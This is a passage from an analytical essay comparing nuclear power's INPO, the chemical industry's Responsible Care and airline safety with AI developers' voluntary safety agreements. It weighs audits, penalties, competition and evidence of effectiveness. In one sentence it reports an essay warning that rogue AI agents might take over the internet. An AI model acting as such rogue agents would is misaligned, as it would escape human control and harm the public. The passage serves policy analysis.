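The strongest penalty comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting widespread problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, which scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

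Critics doubt that either the NRC or INPO is as tough as this story suggests. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of leaving some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists has faulted INPO for being lenient with some plants, and has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

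Still, the plants improved a great deal. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 percent of the power it could have produced. By 2010 the figure was about 91 percent, INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, testified that year (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six.

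It is hard to know how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no outsiders to compare them with, and federal rules and operators' experience were improving at the same time. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) presents evidence that nuclear insurance premiums and plant safety are related. But NEIL charges safer plants less, so we would expect this relationship even if no plant had ever improved to get a discount.

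The rise in output also gave operators a large private benefit. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, going from 63 to 91 percent of capacity means about 2.5 million more megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed $40 each, the extra power would bring in about $98 million a year, or roughly 100 times the reactor's share of INPO's budget. Plants had to spend far more than that share on training and repairs, but much of the work that made reactors safer also kept them running. A utility could therefore want INPO's help for its own benefit, even if other utilities did nothing.

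### Shared liability had not been enough

Congress made nuclear operators share each other's losses before the Three Mile Island accident. Since 1975, the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, has required every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant exhausts that plant's insurance. This closely resembles Friedman's proposal to make AI developers pay for each other's disasters. Yet Trout points out that operators formed no mutual insurer and no effective policing body until after the accident, once they had also started paying premiums up front.

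The sums help explain why. At first, each operator owed at most $5 million per reactor for an accident. About 70 reactors were running by 1979. An operator who believed the government's estimate of one serious accident per 20,000 years of running a reactor would have expected to pay no more than $17,500 a year for each reactor. Under the insurers' estimate of one per 400 years, that figure would have been no more than $875,000.

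An operator that expects to pay $17,500 has almost no reason to inspect its neighbors. This precedent doesn't refute Friedman, because the sums in his scheme would be thousands of times larger and the nuclear version had existed for only four years. But it does suggest that charging companies only after a disaster will do little to influence those that don't expect a disaster.

### Why chemical companies started Responsible Care

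In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. From 1980 to 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a chemical plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The biggest companies realized that none of them could repair the industry's reputation alone.

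In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, adopted Responsible Care, a program that had begun in Canada. It required every member to follow ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. Members had much the same motive as the nuclear operators, but their program was far weaker.

The codes prescribed activities but set no required results. For example, members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases," but each chose its own target. A company could comply by redesigning its production to emit less poison or by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, with no outside check required, and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive.

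The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody for this in the program's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." One reason for the lack of expulsions was antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking an agreement.

### What members' pollution showed

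King and Lenox (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000) tested the program using the emissions data that factories must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members. They tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in each year. The gap between this estimate and the plant's actual emissions showed whether it was cleaner or dirtier than its peers. They averaged these gaps for each company and tracked the averages from year to year.

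Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. Once in the program, members improved more slowly than non-members, falling behind by about 0.045 standard deviations in plants' emissions a year.

That difference was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in a stricter one that controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. The stricter test depends on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it could easily miss a real effect. Neither analysis found any sign that membership helped, but whether it did harm is less certain.

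The rest of the industry did cut emissions faster after 1990. The average non-member's yearly cut grew by about 11 percentage points, compared with less than 2 points for the average member. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn activists' and regulators' attention to companies outside it. They also raise the possibility that members had reported their emissions more fully at the start, which made them look dirtier than they were.

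They also explain why a careless company would want to join. If every company in the program looks equally responsible, one that does little gets the same protection from critics as one that does a lot. An AI developer could use a safety floor in the same way if outsiders knew only that it had signed.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later found an even worse result for pollution, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To account for companies choosing whether to join, the study relied partly on which companies had belonged to the trade association before the program existed. It estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so members lost roughly four years of progress.

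The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that joining prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A second method gave an effect less than a quarter as large, but even that smaller effect would have saved $180 million a year.

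Private benefit may explain the difference. An explosion wrecks a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so a member that learns how to prevent one has a strong reason to do so. Pollution mostly harms the neighbors, so a company that cuts it gets only a small part of the benefit. If this explanation is right, companies followed the program's advice where they benefited and ignored much of the rest. A skeptical AI developer might likewise follow a safety floor's advice on reliability and neglect its tests for rare dangers.

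### What outside certification added

From 2005 the program required an outside certifier to check every member, which seemed to fix its main weakness. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 members' and other plants before and after the change, from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which used 1,460 plants over nearly the same period, found no significant effect on accidents.

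A possible reason is that a certifier can check only what a code requires. If the code requires a waste-reduction plan, the certifier can confirm that the plan exists even if the plant keeps polluting. For the accident result, another possible explanation is that members had already made the easy improvements by 2005.

These findings complicate the advice Andrew King later drew from his research. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that programs work better when outsiders can pressure members and impartial evaluators check them. INPO had both, including pressure from the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." Responsible Care eventually got the evaluators, but no agency behind them could shut down a plant for violating the codes.

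This gives AI developers a reason to be careful about what they ask their new auditors to do. An auditor who confirms that a company has a policy for testing models does much the same job as the chemical industry's certifiers. It would be more useful for the auditor to repeat some of the tests.

### What AI developers have promised each other

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Each promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in February 2025. The policy had to say what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

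As with the chemical codes, each company set its own limits, and nobody was assigned to inspect it. METR counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The other eight signers faced no penalty. xAI published a draft on time and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

The best-known accusation of a broken promise concerns Google. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused the company of violating the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and publishing details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its promises. There was no agreed deadline for publishing such details and no one to rule on the dispute, so both sides could maintain their positions.

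The commitments had some effect. Several companies wrote their first safety policies to meet the deadline, and some laws now require such policies. But companies can change these policies. When OpenAI revised its own in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to say so publicly first. This resembles the threat that sustains the safety floor in the repeated game, except that OpenAI's applies to any rival that releases such a system, including one that never signed the commitments.

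The Frontier Model Forum looks more like the early INPO. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023 to develop safety practices and share what they learned, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. xAI was not among these six. In 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models and threats they had noticed, which should help them prevent misuse.

However, the Forum was not set up to inspect its members or grade them in front of each other. In 2023 its founders and several philanthropists put a little over $10 million into a fund for outside safety research, about a tenth of what INPO spends in a year. Trout thinks the Forum might grow into an AI version of INPO but that it has "a very long way to go."

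On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk quoted the essay and wrote, "Dario is right." None of the three specified a pace, and Amodei himself wanted democracies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed.

Amodei's one specific promise was that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access," with offices, badges and company laptops, whatever its rivals did. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). An evaluator who works in the building can notice things that never reach a written report, such as a team skipping a test to meet a deadline.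 But the companies made their promises separately, so either can withdraw without the other's agreement.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to warn each other of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate," but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" makes the testing promise hard to break, since a company that skips a test can say it wasn't appropriate.

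Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, so they don't object to joint promises in general. Meta had also refused to sign Europe's code of practice.

### Whether any skeptics have signed

These agreements are weak evidence of what a skeptical developer would do, because many of the people behind them fear catastrophe. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei's September essay warned that rogue agents might take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months.

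They had business reasons too. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. We can't tell from the endorsements which reason mattered more, so they aren't evidence that business reasons alone are enough.

Developers who fear catastrophic risk don't always hold back either. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 and later that month signed an open letter asking every developer to pause work on the most powerful models for at least six months.

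Meta and Nvidia are a closer test of whether developers who doubt catastrophic risk will accept a shared safety floor. Meta signed the Seoul commitments while Yann LeCun was its chief AI scientist, a year after he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were ridiculous. Nvidia signed them too, and later the White House accord, although Jensen Huang, who runs the company, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI.

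This is weak evidence that doubters will sign. LeCun didn't set Meta's policy, and Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so a promise about models restricts it less than it restricts OpenAI. Both companies also signed agreements that carried no penalties. Their signatures are consistent with the view that a skeptical company will join when the commitments are light and governments are watching, but they don't show that it would stay once the commitments became burdensome.

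### How far AI resembles either industry

| | US nuclear power | Responsible Care | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 utilities in 2010 | About 160 companies in 1996 | 6 companies |
| Compete for the same customers? | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks | Other utilities' staff, INPO and the NRC | The member itself, joined by outside certifiers from 2005 | Outside auditors, not all yet hired |
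| Heaviest penalty | Shutdown | Expulsion | None |
| Public measures of results | Power output, shutdowns | Reported emissions | Few agreed measures |

AI is closer to the chemical industry on most of these points, of which competition may be the most important. When INPO began, utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices that regulators approved. A utility didn't lose customers to its neighbors when it closed a reactor for repairs or taught them a better way to train operators, so it gained almost nothing by racing ahead of them. An AI developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival within weeks.

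Airlines became very safe while still competing with one another. In the 1950s, they had 14 or 15 major accidents a year, and four in five Americans were unwilling to fly. The oil spill commission reports that by 1991 they had four or five a year, even though they were flying at least ten times as much. Boeing worked closely with the federal regulator because it couldn't sell many planes if the public was afraid of them. In September, Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told reporters that "we don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," and suggested that people should judge AI by the same standard.

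AI has had no accident like Three Mile Island. The closest event may be July's break-in at Hugging Face, after which businesses kept buying OpenAI's models at about the same rate. Legislators reacted more strongly than customers did. If that pattern holds, a shared reputation matters to AI developers mainly because it affects the laws they face, and developers who doubt catastrophic risk have less reason to protect it when no law is likely.

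Developers would also have trouble copying INPO's inspections. Utilities can send their own engineers into each other's plants because they have few commercial secrets. When oil companies considered a similar body, Michael Bromwich, the federal official in charge of offshore drilling, warned that they might be reluctant to reveal confidential technology to one another. AI developers have even more to hide, since a rival's engineer could memorize a method worth $100 million during a visit. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would avoid this problem if they worked for neither company, but someone would have to pay them enough that they didn't leave to join one of the developers.

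The small number of leading AI developers is an advantage. In the example with 26 utilities, each utility's own reactors accounted for only a twenty-sixth of the risk to its business. With five equally risky developers, each would account for a fifth, so each would gain more from its own care. Each would also find it easier to watch the others because there would be fewer of them. But running a nuclear reactor requires a license, while anyone can start developing AI without permission, and anyone can download a capable model.

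Because AI developers don't need a license, their agreements also have no regulator like the NRC behind them. As a warning, the oil spill commission cites a voluntary program, begun in 2004, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess much of their own risk. The SEC's chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated how a fall in house prices would affect them. The European Union can now fine AI developers and restrict their models, so it might eventually serve as a regulator like the NRC, but the White House accord gives no American agency that power.

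Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an AI agreement was working. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required thousands of plants, inside and outside the program, to report their emissions in the same way every year. AI developers publish no comparable record of accidents, failed tests or time spent on safety. If a safety floor required one, researchers could compare members with companies outside it, and members with poor records would find it harder to benefit from the others' reputation.

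AI developers have moved faster than the nuclear utilities did. They reached the White House accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, while the utilities founded INPO nine months after Three Mile Island. But INPO did not convince operators that it had real power over them until the Peach Bottom firings in 1988, nine years after the accident. AI developers may not have that long, since Gan's baseline company goes from automated programming to superhuman AI in 18 months.
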